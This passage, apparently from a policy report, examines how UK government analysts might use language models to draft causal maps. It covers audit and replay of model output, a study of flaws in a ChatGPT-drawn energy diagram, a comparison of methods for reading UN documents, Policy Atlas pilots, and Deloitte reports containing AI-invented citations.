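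The Government Analysis Function asks for analysis to be repeatable. It doesn't require methods that involve chance to give identical results, but the results of a repeat should be as expected. An auditor can't check this from stored outputs alone. They need a replay to check where the map came from and a set of fresh runs to check how much it varies.

Reinholtz and colleagues had ChatGPT draw a causal loop diagram of how new energy technologies reach the market, using a paper's abstract and a problem statement. One expert reviewed the diagram and found faults with eight of its variables. For example, it had projected demand raising today's market price, when it should affect willingness to invest. It also had a single variable for federal and state policies, although strict environmental rules discourage investment and tax incentives encourage it. Reinholtz and colleagues did not do repeated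 fresh runs, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about stability.

The researchers then spent an hour rewriting the prompts, mainly to add rules for naming variables and choosing signs. They thought the new diagram was substantially better but did not formally analyse it. A replay would have reproduced either diagram exactly, including the faults in the first. The researchers also recommend storing a source sentence, a citation or an expert's note with every link, which would help a reviewer find such faults more than a replay would.

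### Four ways of reading 63 documents

Most experience with language models in policy analysis is with general document reading. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, compared four ways of finding themes in 63 United Nations documents on artificial intelligence published between 2017 and 2024. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) presents the results.

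| Method | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents | The deepest reading, and the standard for the other three | Slow |
| A statistical program grouped words that often appear together | 14 rough topics | No quotations to check |
| Analysts used a customised GPT-4 in a chat window, following a written procedure | 713 labelled passages, each with a quotation, which analysts grouped into 12 themes | Some spurious output, and instructions not always followed |
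| A script sent each document to a GPT model | 473 labelled passages with quotations, in 57 overlapping themes that the researchers cut to 9 | Heavy merging afterwards |

All four methods found the same main subjects, such as human rights and security. Only the experts caught relationships that the documents left implicit. This is a bad sign for causal maps, since writers often leave out the middle steps between a policy and its effect. But the chat method used a 2024 model, and a current one may do better.

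The study did not test causal links. A list of themes has no arrows or signs, so the results can't show how often a model would reverse cause and effect. The passage counts don't measure accuracy either, since a longer list may include more mistakes.

The script looked fully automatic, but it read each document separately and so produced overlapping themes. The researchers wrote the rules for merging them, and they say that whoever writes such rules decides which themes exist. The merging step applies most directly to causal maps, because an analyst who merges a map's factors also decides which nodes it has.

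### What departments have tried

Policy Atlas has been used more widely inside government. Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking* reports that roughly 100 people in British departments had tried it by September 2026 and that it had been used for more than 1,000 searches. An official describes a problem, and the tool searches one database of academic work and another of policy documents. It then screens the results and produces a summary with citations.

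*What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in the health department, with 40 users, and the Cabinet Office, with 10. Users said they found relevant evidence much faster, but one research officer added that understanding and weighing it took as long as before. The people who built the tool gathered and selected these comments, so the comments are good evidence of demand but not of accuracy.

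The pilots did not test causal maps. Nesta plans a feature that would map how an intervention leads to its outcome, but in September 2026 only the evidence search was in use. The Department for Business and Trade has built a similar prototype, which suggests themes for a review and recommends papers to read (*Transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence*, 2025).

The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that many AI pilots showed promise but were slow to expand. Teams found it hard to show value early, and departments often did the same work in parallel.

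The evidence about maps comes from elsewhere:

| Work | Who did it | Did a language model draft it? | Is it a causal map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Atlas pilots | Officials, with Nesta | Yes | No |
| Turobov and Coyle's comparison | University researchers | In two of the four methods | No |
| Central bank speeches | Makers of mapping software | Yes | Yes |
| Diagram of new energy technologies | Engineering researchers | Yes | Yes |
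| Defra's evidence maps, 2023 | 36 officials with printed cards | No | Yes |

None of these cases involves a government department using a language model to make a causal map. Officials may well be making such maps without publishing them, since the transparency rules rarely require publication. But the success of a search tool is not evidence that a department can rely on the causal links a language model proposes.

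### The invented references in an Australian report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind a scheme that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published the report in July 2025. The next month it emerged that the report cited sources that did not exist, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

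The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had approved some uses of AI for the review, including reading computer code. According to official letters quoted in *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, an article in the human resources magazine HRD, Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte confirmed that these tools probably contributed to the errors. The department warned in a letter to the firm that the errors risked undermining the report's "substance and credibility".

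Looking up every reference would have caught the invented ones. In the fuel duty record, this is the check of source and page, which fails if there is no document to open. Someone independent of Deloitte's team should have made this check on the final text, because the tools were still completing citations at the publishing stage and an earlier check could have missed the new errors.

The field for the model version would have been less reliable. Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used ChatGPT and a tool called MyAssist for the publishing tasks, but the corrected report mentioned only a GPT-4o system that the employment department had licensed. An auditor can compare a quotation with its source but usually has to trust the team's account of which tools it used. The online page for Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) also lists further corrections,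 made in February 2026 to a version that had already replaced the original.

Similar cases have followed. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a health report for a Canadian province that attached the names of real researchers to studies that did not exist. A checker who only recognised the names would have missed the fakes. In October 2026, Western Australia sought a refund for an AI-aided report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Looking up the references would not catch the wrong sums, which someone has to recalculate.

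None of these reports was a causal map, and an invented reference does not prove that the conclusion it is cited for is wrong. Text extraction carries less risk of invented references than writing a report, because the analyst supplies the documents. The risk returns when a team asks the model to find studies that support links already on the map.

### Shared maps and the choice of method

Mulgan argues for a public "knowledge twin" in every ministry partly by comparison with economics. Governments publish their fiscal plans and much of the modelling behind them, and independent bodies such as the Institute for Fiscal Studies examine the assumptions. He thinks other departments should get used to the same scrutiny. Outsiders have little to examine unless a ministry publishes its assumptions about cause and effect.

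The alternative to a machine-assisted map may also be no explicit map. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls seeing a few people in Downing Street produce a policy overnight for announcement the next morning. She also describes a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales, which launched in 2014 without a pilot and paid private companies partly by results. Data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

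A causal map could have shown that the payments depended on a result that the ministry could not measure in time. But by Gilbert's account, anyone working in probation could have explained the problem, and staff objected at the time. The ministry went ahead anyway. A published map might have helped mainly by making those objections harder to ignore, which supports Mulgan's emphasis on openness more than his emphasis on language models.

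Nesta also favours shared tools, including searchable networks of people, documents and knowledge across government. It wants departments to organise their records first, because an AI tool that draws on scattered or outdated files will reproduce their gaps. It would require every AI tool used in policymaking to come with a simple explanation of how it reached its output. For a causal map, the quotations and the merging rules would show this better than an explanation written by the model.

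Turobov and Coyle accept that departments will use language models, but they treat the choice of method as a governance decision, with trade-offs between speed, cost, depth and control. They want each department's accountable officer to approve the method, every product made with a model to have a written procedure, and analysts to do the interpreting. They also want the centre of government to decide whether the state will run its own models, because both language model methods they tested sent documents to an outside company. Mulgan's plan also depends on government models, so the two sides agree on part of what government lacks.

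Views differ on how much a shared map can settle. Suppose one study finds that fuel duty raises the cost of driving for rural households with no bus service, and another finds that city drivers switch to public transport. A team that merges both into one node called "cost of driving" will give ministers a simpler map that hides the difference between the two groups. This could happen even if every quotation were accurate and every link had an approved record. Choosing between one node and two requires a judgement about whose costs matter, even with a better language model.

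If several departments used the same map, that choice would affect them all. The Government Analysis Function has rules for models with many users, which it considers more likely to be used outside their intended purpose. It suggests a steering group of senior members from each main user group. For a shared map of fuel duty, that would mean officials from the Treasury and the transport, health and rural affairs departments agreeing on the nodes before anyone ran a forecast.
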